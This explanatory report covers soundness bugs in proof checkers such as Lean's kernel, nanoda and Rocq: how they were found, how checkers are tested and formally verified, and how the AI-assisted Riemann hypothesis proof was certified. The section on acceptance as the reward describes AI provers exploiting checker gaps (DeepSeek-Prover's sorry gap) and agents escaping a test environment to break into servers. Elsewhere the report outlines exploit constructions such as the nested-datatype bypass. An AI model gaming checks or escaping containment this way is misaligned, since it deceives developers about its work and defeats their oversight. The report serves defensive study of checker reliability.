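Testing with formulas generated from typed lambda terms would have revealed none of the 13 faults. Eleven are in code that a formula made of atoms and arrows doesn't use, and the nested-datatype bug of July belongs with them. Generating more terms of the same kind wouldn't have exposed these faults, because the terms would still contain no datatype, module or recursive function.

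Simply typed terms do use the equality cache, but they can't make it fail. To check an application M N, the kernel compares the type of N with the type that M expects, and it may store the answer. Simple types contain nothing to compute, so two of them are equal only if they are the same formula, which the direct test always recognises. If a equals b and b equals c, the direct test also finds that a equals c, so the stored groups never add an answer that the test wouldn't have given. Even millions of these inputs would miss the bug, although a tool that measures which lines of code the tests execute would have marked the cache's code as covered.

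The reference counter would also have run constantly. A 32-bit counter can take about 4.3 billion values. Tarau's 4.5 million normal forms up to size 15 contain fewer than 75 million variables, λs and applications in total, so even holding all of them in memory at once would use under 2% of the counter's range. Random sampling can't produce typed terms large enough to close this gap.

Hulin's bug comes closest to what the lambda calculus can express. A term such as λx.y, in which nothing introduces y, is an easy test case that a checker should reject, because it proves nothing without an assumption about y. If a tester had submitted terms like this as theorems, the kernel would have correctly rejected them, and the tester might have stopped there. To find the missing check, the tester would have had to put the same term in another kind of declaration and run the test inside Lean, since the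 bug did not affect proofs that comparator had exported.

### Generators that would come closer

Hulin's bug suggests testing every known-bad term in every kind of declaration that can hold it. Lean has only a few kinds, so this multiplies the number of tests by a small factor. A tester could check settings in a similar way, by ending every random sequence of Rocq commands with a proof that the kernel must reject because of its universe levels. If the kernel accepts the proof when universe checking should be on, an earlier command has left it off.

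Testing the equality cache requires types that involve computation, such as types that mention numbers, so a generator would have to go beyond the simply typed lambda calculus. The generator wouldn't need to know which expressions are equal, because the tester can run the same equality checks in the kernel in two different orders and compare the results. After the repair, each result depends only on the two expressions being compared, so any difference between the runs is an error.

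Lean's developers could compile a test version with an 8-bit reference counter instead of a 32-bit one. The counter would overflow at 256 references, which small terms can reach. The imaginary checker with a 256-row table would have failed just as easily if its developers had tested a version with four rows. Limits like these are easy to shrink, but developers have to identify them first.

Datatypes are the biggest gap, and the hardest to fill. A generator would have to produce declarations with parameters, nesting and recursion, including subtly malformed ones, and determine which of them the kernel should reject. Lean's developers have found a partial substitute for that last step. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the kernel now checks that the computation rules of each recursor it generates preserve types, as every computation step in the simply typed calculus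 does. Checking only that the result has some type would be too weak, because a function still missing an argument also has a type, but the wrong one. The kernel will report any recursor that fails this check, so a generator of random datatypes needs no separate oracle for such errors.

Changing valid files is still the way to test many features at once that takes the least work. Cai and colleagues mutated certificates and found three bugs that made BCF's checker dereference a null pointer, at seven places in its code. The smallest certificate that triggers such an error is 180 bytes long, and there are far too many possible files of that length to list them all.

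Two programs can each be correct and still produce an error together if they interpret the same input differently. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes checkers that AI agents built, together with proofs of their correctness. Before finalizing the definition of one input language, the project put it through six independent reviews. Four found serious errors, although the automatic validator reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer wrote a symbol that the trusted reader and the checker's parser split up differently, so the two programs processed different problems and together certified a false result. A generator of lambda terms that always names its variables x, y and z would never find this error, but one that also used spaces, quotation marks and unusual characters might.

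### When acceptance is the reward

In all these searches, people asked the model to break the checker or at least to look for faults. Training can produce the same behaviour without such a request, because rewarding every accepted proof pushes the model towards any input that the checker wrongly accepts.

Some developers train provers by collecting the accepted proofs and training the next version of the model on them. Suppose a share e of the model's attempts uses a trick that the checker always accepts, and honest attempts succeed at a rate s. If the next version imitates the accepted attempts in proportion to their number, its share of tricks e′ satisfies

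e′ / (1 − e′) = (1 / s) × e / (1 − e).

On hard problems, where only 1% of honest attempts succeed, each round of training multiplies the odds of a trick by 100. If tricks start as one attempt in a million, they make up about one in 10,000 after the first round, 1% after the second, half after the third and 99% after the fourth. On easy problems, where half the honest attempts succeed, the odds only double each round, so tricks take about 20 rounds to reach half. Real training is less regular and often includes other filters, but it favors tricks most on the hard problems that developers most want to solve, and a proof of False works on all of them.

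Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often an AI prover's apparent successes relied on a flaw in Lean. A Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean records that the theorem depends on an axiom called sorryAx. In version 4.9.0, one tactic sometimes left a gap without producing the usual warning. The developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had already reported that their model exploited this. Vamshi and Yang ran the model on 659 competition problems and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. With 32 attempts per problem, this check led them to discard 4 apparent successes from ordinary sampling and 11 from a tree search. With 128 attempts, the numbers rose to 8 and 19. They do not attribute the higher numbers to the tree search.

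The kernel worked correctly here, because sorryAx was recorded in all of these proofs. The usual test for success was weaker, as it only looked for the word "sorry" and compiler errors. So the case shows that models find and keep using a gap in whatever check decides whether a proof counts, but it doesn't show a model finding a gap in a kernel.

People close to Lean disagree about how often AI systems exploit bugs in the checker to get a proof accepted. In March 2026 de Moura wrote that AI companies' systems do sometimes do this. In December, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. The DeepSeek model seems to be a counterexample if bugs in tactics count as bugs in Lean. De Moura may also know of training runs that the companies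 haven't published. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* raises a related doubt about whether OpenAI's models found all their kernel bugs in deliberate searches or came across some while cheating on other tasks.

There is better evidence that agents attack other software to complete a task. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents working on hacking exercises escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer to their exercise by cheating. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand, but the agents got out by combining several unknown vulnerabilities. Unlike a model writing proofs, those agents had been told to hack something, but a kernel is also a tested program that a model has to get past to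 earn its reward.

One defence is to mix false statements into the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the developers know something is broken. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute compared this defence to the soundness test that, as he recalled, starts competitions for theorem provers. He doubted it would work as well for language models, because a model may not try to prove a blatantly false statement.

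Generated formulas could supply any number of false statements for these tests. A formula with a false row in its truth table is unprovable in Lean, and the Mints transformation can disguise it. Rute's objection still applies, though, because a capable model can work out the truth table and detect that the formula is false. Statements that closely resemble open problems would work better, but somebody would have to know that they are false.

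### Do repairs make checkers converge?

De Moura argues that these attacks are good for checkers in the long run. Each reported exploit leads to a repair and becomes a permanent test, so the checkers converge on correctness. If a kernel has finitely many bugs and each repair removes one without adding another, the bugs eventually run out.

The record since March partly supports him. Lean's developers fixed the faults quickly and often strengthened the surrounding code. Breitner calls the wave of kernel bugs a "short spike". The official kernel rejects every invalid proof in the arena, including the many added since June.

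But Hulin and OpenAI's models found the seven soundness bugs in Lean's kernel and runtime within five months of a search that had found none there. Most of the bugs were in basic parts of the system and were probably already present in March. A quiet period can therefore mean either that no bugs remain or that current models can't find the remaining ones, and there is no way to tell which until a better model arrives. Both bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* expect more soundness bugs in Lean. Their $256 bet is only on whether a flawed AI proof will fool experts for at least 48 hours within a year.

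Repairs have also been less final than the argument assumes. After Hulin's bug, the developers added the missing check for free variables, but OpenAI's search soon led them to add similar checks elsewhere. They fixed the function behind the projection bug, then found and fixed a copy of the old version in another file. In Rocq, two of the three guard checker faults were gone in version 9.2.0, but the third remained.

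The kernel is changing at the same time. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes a plan to renovate it, with another developer reviewing each change for new soundness bugs. The kernel also depends on code that Lean's developers don't control. Until August, the official Linux releases used an old version of the arithmetic library GMP with bugs that could, in rare cases, make Lean accept wrong results.

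Several checkers can also make the same mistake. Nanoda and the official kernel both accepted the false proof based on projections, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. In July, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Nanoda has since rejected several exploits that AI systems built against the official kernel, so his doubt now looks too strong, though in those cases the people running the search already knew that the proofs were false.

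The weakest assumption is that somebody reports each exploit. Stérin, Hulin and Selsam were looking for bugs and told the checkers' developers. Nobody reports an exploit that a model finds in training unless the model's developers examine the accepted proofs, because otherwise they see only a higher score. The model then keeps using the exploit, and the kernel bug goes unfixed. Attacks improve a checker only if people can recognise a false proof, which is much harder when the theorem is a plausible new result than when it is False.

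A series of failed attacks can't settle the matter either, for the reason Dybjer gave about tests in general. Kang and Kim prove that a better source of guesses doesn't remove this limit; it only changes which exploits are found first.

Failed attacks can still help to estimate how many bugs remain, provided that two searches examine the same version independently. If one search finds *a* bugs, the other finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same bugs, the total is about *a* × *b* / *c*. Biologists use this formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For BCF's checker, random tests found five bugs and AI tools found nine, including three that the tests also found, so the estimated total is 15. Cai and colleagues know of 13. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it is too low if both searches miss the same difficult bugs. The formula can't be applied to Lean using the 2026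 campaigns, because the developers fixed each batch of bugs as it came in and later searches could not find them again.

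## AI-written proofs that reached a checker

In July 2026 a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel by exploiting a bug. In November the kernel accepted a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI models helped to write both. Because the kernel accepted both, people needed other evidence to tell which one was correct.

### A false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with the help of AI, that "refuted" the conjecture without using "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

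On 28 July, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

The bug was in the code for nested datatypes. A datatype is nested if it occurs inside another datatype in its own definition, like a tree that keeps its branches in a list of trees. To handle the tree definition, the kernel makes a copy of the list type that holds only trees. It checks the copy and the tree type together, then translates the result back.

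Suppose the outer type takes an argument that its contents never mention, such as a number on the label of a box of trees. The special copy has no label, so the kernel dropped the label before checking it. An attacker could put an ill-typed expression in the label, and the kernel would still accept the datatype. According to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the published exploit applied one structure's first-component projection to a value of an unrelated type. This let one type pass for another and led to a proof of False without axioms, even with all the kernel's checks switched on.

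Ordinary Lean code could not have defined this datatype, because Lean's front end, which translates users' code into terms for the kernel, checks the argument and reports the error. One of the bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a Lean metaprogrammer, found that writing the bad definition as ordinary code produces an error before the kernel receives it. Kumar's file bypassed the front end, using a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

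The front end's check also helps explain why the bug lasted so long. VulnCheck lists every release before 4.32.2 as affected, but in ordinary use the front end stopped the bad input first. A test suite written in ordinary Lean code would have missed the bug for the same reason.

### Why a second checker accepted it

Unlike Hulin's bug, this one worked even against comparator, as Lean (2026) warned in the notes for version 4.32.2. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted Kumar's file, even though nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel dropped.

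That version had an unrelated bug. It didn't check that a projection, a term that takes a component out of a structure, named the right type of structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and nanoda had a fix about a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar's file combined the two bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted into the place that the official kernel never inspected. VulnCheck's record attributes the projection bug to the official kernel as well, but de Moura attributes it only to nanoda.

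If two checkers each accept one in a thousand invalid proofs, and their errors are independent, both will accept about one in a million. This calculation assumes that the invalid proofs are random, so it doesn't apply to a file that combines one bug from each checker. Running lean4lean as a third checker would probably not have helped, because its code for datatypes was ported from the official kernel and had the same bug.

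The file appeared only days after nanoda's fix, and de Moura reports two explanations for the timing. Kumar believes it was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Breitner suggests that the bugs surfaced together because models had become strong enough to find them. Other events that month support Breitner's explanation. Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol had found their kernel bug by 22 July, and OpenAI's models found more at the end of the month. Still, both explanations could be true. Even if the model never saw the report, an attacker can use a public bug report to fool anyone who hasn't updated their checker.

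### How people knew it was false

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" when he launched his company, which uses Candle, a verified proof checker he helped write. He wasn't trying to fool anyone for long, and the bettors add that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the trick. Kumar chose to use the bug, so the case doesn't show an AI system cheating on its own initiative.

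A refutation of a famous conjecture tends to get that kind of review, but the same bug could have proved any statement, including a believable lemma in the middle of a long proof, where far fewer people would have looked for a trick.

No existing test suite contributed to the discovery. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* records that sonanoda, an experimental checker derived from nanoda, rejected all 49 of the arena's invalid proofs in June 2026. Sonanoda probably had the projection bug too, because nanoda's own fix came only in July. By the rule of three, the 49 rejections would put the failure rate below about 6% if the tests were a random sample of future invalid proofs, but Kumar's file was not a random draw.

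A short test using an untypable term such as λx.x x would probably have exposed the missing check. The ill-typed argument didn't have to be a clever projection, because the official kernel ignored whatever was there. But the tester would have had to put the term on the label of a nested datatype and send the definition directly to the kernel.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with one axiom too many

The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem by Trail of Bits was also a deliberate fake. It exploited the faulty compiled code for cutting pieces out of text. Lean marked it as correct with blue ticks, but listing its axioms revealed a fourth in addition to Lean's three standard ones. This check would not have worked on the Collatz file, because the kernel bug did not show up in the list of axioms.

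The proof's size was also suspicious, since Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of the theorem has 13 million lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error behind the bug about three hours after the report, and five days after it they fixed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code. A tester could have found this mismatch by comparing the two on random inputs, but only if the inputs included extremely large positions.

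### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function, which maps complex numbers to complex numbers, is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. The announcement was four pages long, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

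Reviewers had reason to be cautious about the release, because AI had written a proof too long for anyone to read, a few months after AI systems had found a series of kernel bugs. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the files contained comments. The metaprogrammer in the bet on Lean's soundness had argued that people can easily find an exploit in a small file, but that a small exploit in a huge file is "a completely different story".

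Yet Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. The communities used four questions that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, had set out eight days before the release:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
- Does the code compile?
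- Does the code prove that statement?
- Is the proof valid?

Only the last question is about the soundness of a checker.

### Whether it was the right theorem

The Xena post shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement, but it will accept a valid proof of a true one that is weaker than the intended theorem. The weaker statement is therefore more dangerous, since someone may have a valid proof of it.

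For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was older than the proof and came from other people. It is part of Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had carefully checked it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formalised it. Written in ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½.

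The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to return a value for every input.

Alpöge also proved the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. The release supplied its own statements of this result, so mathematicians had to examine them afresh. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them by removing conditions one at a time. One condition limits the claim to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. If the condition also allowed a real part of 0, the claim would be false, because some of these functions have such zeros.

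A name could be redefined somewhere in the 17 million lines of code, so the theorem's name in the main file doesn't establish what was proved. To rule this out, the community put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

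### Which programs checked it

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran most of the available checkers with the help of Claude Code. By the evening of 20 November, he had these results:

| Checker | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | No rejections |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running | Can use only one processor thread |
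| nanoda | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 files | Five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
| Older con-leche and con-ron | Declined | One datatype not supported |

By the time the communities published their statement, the official kernel had also accepted the export, in a check that malicious code in the Lean files could not interfere with. Dozens of people, including Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo, compiled the proof and obtained the same export. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he compiled the proof, replayed it in the kernel, ran nanoda and listed the axioms, and found no problems.

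Con-leche matters most here because it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Trust in its result therefore doesn't depend on how many bugs people have found so far. Breitner had only just created it when the Riemann proof appeared, so it had hardly been used.

The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text bug that Trail of Bits found. However, the theorems depend on only the three standard axioms, and a proof that exploited the bug would have depended on an additional one.

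Jay reports that the checkers Tenet and tenet-jvm also accepted the proof. In the Lean Kernel Arena's tests, tenet-jvm accepts one of the 97 invalid proofs, so its acceptance alone would be weaker evidence than nanoda's. The arena also had an indirect influence, because Lean's developers used it to encourage people to write more checkers. However, the communities' statement relies on the agreement of separate programs and on the soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron, and does not cite any test results.

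### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The first attempts to shorten the proof failed. Jay describes a community project that removed code the final theorems never used. Removing this code could shorten the proof by at most about 8%, and the shortened version did not compile. The project also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the mathematical tools for that argument, many of which Mathlib lacked.

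On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a thorough rewrite in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Many more people can check the compact edition themselves, because it builds in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine if Mathlib is already available, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented one.

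Rubinstein ran six kernels on the compact edition, including the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and all of them accepted it. The run took five hours. He could not use comparator's sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, on his computers, but Sutherland got the same result in runs with the sandbox.

The rewrite also makes a hidden exploit less likely. If one of the original files had used a kernel bug to prove a false lemma, anyone rewriting the argument would have had to copy the trick or find a real proof. A copied trick would be much easier to spot in the rewrite's 76,000 lines. But the two versions are not fully independent, because people at Anthropic produced both with Claude and both follow the same argument.

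People have been slower to understand the proof. The last part of the argument shows that a zero in the wrong place would contradict a bound on certain sums over the primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* records that two kernels checked this part separately, taking the bound as an assumption. The bound is much harder. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft dated 22 November, reduces it to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Jay estimates that the 76,000 lines would fill just under 1,300 pages if they became ordinary prose at the same rate as the original.

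Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) applies the method to another family of functions. This supports the ideas behind the method in a way that rerunning a checker on the same file can't, although the paper's Lean code assumes three published results and covers only the deduction from them.

### How much a single case can prove

The Collatz file shows that an official kernel and an independent checker can accept the same false proof. This one example is almost no help in estimating how often that happens, because nobody knows how many AI-written proofs people have run through both checkers, or how many of those proofs were invalid.

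The known cases are also a biased sample. Kumar and Trail of Bits chose famous theorems, and both meant their fakes to attract attention. If a checker has accepted an AI system's false proof of an unremarkable lemma and nobody has noticed, people currently count that proof as a success.

The Riemann proof can't fill this gap, because a proof known to be valid can't show whether a checker would accept an invalid one. It did test whether the checkers could accept a very large valid proof, with an export about ten times the size of Mathlib's. That test exposed two kinds of failure, the unsupported datatype and lean4lean's five timeouts.

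Much of the confidence in this proof came from work specific to the Riemann hypothesis, so it does not carry over to the next proof. Xena's post contrasts it with Axiom's Lean proof, from the same autumn, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them not in Mathlib. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

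## Proofs about checkers and independent implementations

Kang and Kim point out that a checker may still have an exploit no matter how many tests it passes. A mathematical proof can rule out exploits because it covers all inputs, including any that an AI system might search for. Several groups have written such proofs about proof checkers. Other programmers have written additional checkers for the same language, hoping that one will reject what another wrongly accepts.

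### Four checkers with proofs

To prove that a checker is sound, its developers first define the rules of the logic mathematically. For simply typed terms, these would be the three typing rules. The developers then prove that whenever the program accepts a term as a proof of a formula, the rules allow that proof. They need a separate proof that the rules allow no proof of False.

| Checker | What the proof establishes | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
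|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRocq, for Rocq | The checker accepts a typing exactly when the formal rules allow it | Every computation ends, and the guard checker is right | Some features that Rocq's standard library needs |
| Candle, for HOL Light | Every theorem that the compiled program produces is true | A set theory strong enough to model the logic | Faults in the hardware |
| Lean4Lean, for Lean | Four central functions return only results that the rules justify | Unproved conjectures about the rules, and one assumption that is strictly false | Datatypes, projections and adding definitions |
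| Keel, for BPF certificates | The checker accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable | Models of C, of Linux and of computer arithmetic | The Linux code that writes the formula |

MetaRocq and its proof are both written in Rocq. According to Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, MetaRocq can't yet check Rocq's standard library. One missing feature is the rule that a function f equals λx.f x. The assumption about the guard checker, which makes sure that recursive functions finish, is serious because three of the faults reported in Rocq in 2026 were in that component, and MetaRocq's proof would not have excluded them. The work on MetaRocq did expose another bug in Rocq, related to the principle that removing unused variables from a context makes no difference.

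Candle's proof goes further and covers the machine code that runs, because its developers compiled Candle with CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof. This was easier for HOL Light than it would be for Lean or Rocq, because HOL Light has a much simpler logic and a tiny kernel.

Keel replaces about five thousand lines of C. Cai and colleagues first wrote the checker as an ordinary Lean program and proved it sound. They then rewrote it in a small subset of C that they had defined in Lean, and proved that the two versions behave the same. They also proved that the C version never misuses memory and that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input, so an attacker can't stall Linux with a certificate that takes too long to check. Keel checks certificates 1.3 times as fast as the code it replaces.

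Lean4Lean's proof is the least complete of the four. The functions it covers include one that tests whether two expressions are equal, two that simplify expressions, and one that infers types. For example, it shows that if the equality test succeeds, the two expressions are equal under Lean's rules. A kernel also has to add new definitions to its store, but the proof doesn't cover this step, which Carneiro considers the most significant gap. The proof also leaves out datatypes and projections, which several of the 2026 exploits used.

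### A bug found by a failed proof

The unfinished proof has already exposed a soundness bug in Lean. To save time, Lean stores a short, fixed-size summary with every expression that records whether it contains unbound variables. When an expression was too deeply nested for the summary to fit, Lean printed an error message but continued with the value 0, which means there are no unbound variables.

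Carneiro had to prove that a shortcut relying on this summary never changes an expression's meaning. The proof failed, and working backwards from the failure led to an exploit. Replacing a universe level u with max(0, u) gives the same level, but after 2²⁴ such replacements, about 16.8 million, Lean no longer detects that the expression depends on u. It therefore treats the expression as equal to the same expression with any other level in place of u, which makes two different universes equal.

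This bug resembles the one in the imaginary checker with a 256-row table. Random tests would almost certainly have missed it, because they would never have nested anything 16.8 million times. The proof had to cover every depth, including that one.

Lean's developers changed the code so that the program now crashes instead of continuing. But the definition in Lean still describes a summary that can overflow, and Lean's logic doesn't represent the crash that would happen first. Lean4Lean's proof therefore assumes that the summary is always right, which is strictly false. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so readers have to trust that the proof uses this one only where it does no harm.

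### What a system cannot prove about itself

Suppose someone proved in Lean, with no extra assumptions, that a checker accepting every valid Lean proof accepts only true theorems. The checker would then never accept a proof of False, so Lean would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that includes basic arithmetic can do this only if it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything.

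Researchers usually get around this limit by assuming something stronger than the system. In 2019 Carneiro proved on paper that Lean's rules are consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding the assumption that any given finite number of inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinities so large that the sets below one of them form a model of set theory. Set theorists have worked with them for decades without finding a contradiction.

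However, that proof was for Lean 3, and it does not directly cover two features of Lean 4. Carneiro has also found an error in a lemma that supported the claim that all types of a term are equal, so that claim is now only a conjecture. The consistency result still holds, because other arguments for it avoid the lemma, but Lean4Lean depends on some form of the conjecture. In January 2026 Carneiro wrote that nobody had yet formalised the soundness proof.

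Gödel's theorem also makes it hard to prove that a checker always finishes, since for logics like these such a proof tends to imply that the logic is consistent. Lean's checker doesn't always finish, because some well-typed terms compute forever. Lean4Lean avoids the problem by stopping after 1,000 nested calls of its main functions. This limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, and stopping early can only cause a false rejection.

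Keel doesn't run into the limit because its formulas are about numbers with a fixed number of bits. Lean's logic is far stronger than the logic of these formulas, so Lean can prove Keel's rules sound outright. Lean can also do this for a checker for simply typed terms, whose soundness follows from truth tables. The limit does apply to Con-leche, the checker for Lean that comes with a soundness proof, so its proof must either assume something that Lean can't prove or be about a checker that rejects some valid Lean proofs.

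Gödel's limit matters less in practice than it might seem. The known exploits of 2026 relied on programs that did not follow the rules, and a proof can exclude such errors even if it assumes the rules are consistent.

### From the model to the machine

A proof about a checker is a proof about a mathematical model of it. Cai and colleagues list what they trust besides the proof:

- the Linux code that writes the formula
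- their definitions of computer arithmetic and of their subset of C
- their description of the Linux functions that Keel calls
- the program that prints Keel as C code
- the C compiler

Lean and the processor also belong on this list, Lean because a bug in its kernel could have let through a false proof about Keel. Trusting the list is still much better than trusting five thousand lines of unverified C, since most of the items are widely used or have little to do with any particular certificate. The researchers also proved that programs in their subset of C behave the same way under their definition as under that of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof.

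Lean4Lean has a wider gap between the program its proof describes and the program that runs. It is written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and its proof covers neither. The text-slicing fault that Trail of Bits found was in this kind of gap. Any theorem about a program that used the faulty function would have stayed true even when the compiled program misbehaved.

The parser, which turns a file into the terms that the checker examines, is easy to overlook. If the parser misreads the formula, even a perfect checker will verify a proof of the wrong statement.

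### Checking an exported proof again

An independent checker reads a finished proof that Lean has exported to a file. It starts with an empty store and goes through the file in order. For each theorem, it checks that the statement makes sense, infers the type of the proof and compares that type with the statement. It doesn't run any of the author's code.

Nanoda, written in Rust, has its own code for reading files, representing terms and comparing them. Users can choose which axioms it allows. Lean4lean is a translation of the official C++ kernel into Lean. It performs the same steps in the same order and uses the official data structure for expressions. Its documentation, Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

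Because lean4lean mirrors the official kernel so closely, it is more useful as a subject for proofs than as an independent check. A failed proof about one often points to a bug in the other, as it did with the stored summaries. A proof about nanoda would reveal much less about the official kernel.

Lean4lean differs from the official kernel in a few places. For example, when a file defines addition, lean4lean checks that a + 0 = a and a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1 before using fast arithmetic. The official kernel skips this check, but an attacker could exploit that only by replacing Lean's basic library, something Lean doesn't support.

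Requiring several checkers to agree also excludes valid proofs that only some of them accept. In the Lean Kernel Arena, nanoda declines two of the 150 valid proofs and lean4lean rejects seven others, so requiring both to accept a proof would exclude nine.

### When two checkers share faults

If two checkers each accept 1,000 of the same million invalid proofs, and their faults are independent, both will accept only about one of the million.

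Now suppose that 20% of each checker's false acceptances come from a fault they share. Both checkers accept those 200 invalid proofs. Of the other 800 that the first checker accepts, the second accepts less than one on average, by coincidence, so both accept about 201 invalid proofs in total.

| Share of false acceptances due to a shared fault | Invalid proofs that fool both checkers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
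| 1% | 11 |
| 20% | 201 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Even a 1% overlap makes the pair eleven times as likely to produce a false acceptance as two independent checkers. With a 20% overlap, the second checker removes only 80% of the false acceptances, instead of the 99.9% it would remove if the two were independent.

Nobody has measured how many faults Lean's checkers share, but the overlap doesn't seem to be tiny. Of the three ways to prove False that OpenAI reported in August 2026, nanoda shared one, the projection bug. Three cases are too few for an estimate, and an AI system chose them. But if a third of all faults were shared, adding nanoda would remove only two-thirds of the false acceptances.

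Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the projection bug, although its author translated it from the official code. Nanoda, whose code is separate, did have it. Shared code makes shared bugs more likely, but checkers with separate code can also have the same bug, because their authors work from the same incomplete description of Lean and find the same parts difficult.

An attacker can do better than these numbers suggest by aiming for the overlap, or by combining separate faults as the Collatz file did.

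### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Users can misunderstand what Lean has checked even when its kernel is correct. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign for natural numbers to mean multiplication, and the second proves 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is right to accept this, because 1 × 0 is 0. But Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0, and listing its axioms reveals nothing unusual. Replaying the file through the kernel doesn't reveal the redefinition either. Rute points out that a replay doesn't even check that the file contains the promised theorem.

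He proposed an official tool that would compare an untrusted proof with a statement from a trusted source. Two programmers had already built prototypes, and Lean's developers now recommend a tool of this kind, comparator. The user gives it a trusted file that contains the statement without a proof, along with a list of allowed axioms. Comparator then does the following:

- It compiles the untrusted proof in isolation and exports the result as plain data.
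- It checks that the exported theorem has exactly the trusted statement, including every definition that the statement uses.
- It checks that the proof uses only the allowed axioms.
- It has the kernel check the exported data in a separate process, where the author's code has never run. It can run nanoda on the data as well.

Rute's example fails the second step, because the plus sign in the trusted statement still means addition.

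The separate process blocks many attacks, including those that exploit three of the five definite soundness bugs that the Lean Language Reference lists for Lean 4.33.0. The other two bugs could still be exploited after the export, so comparator's users also needed an external checker such as nanoda.

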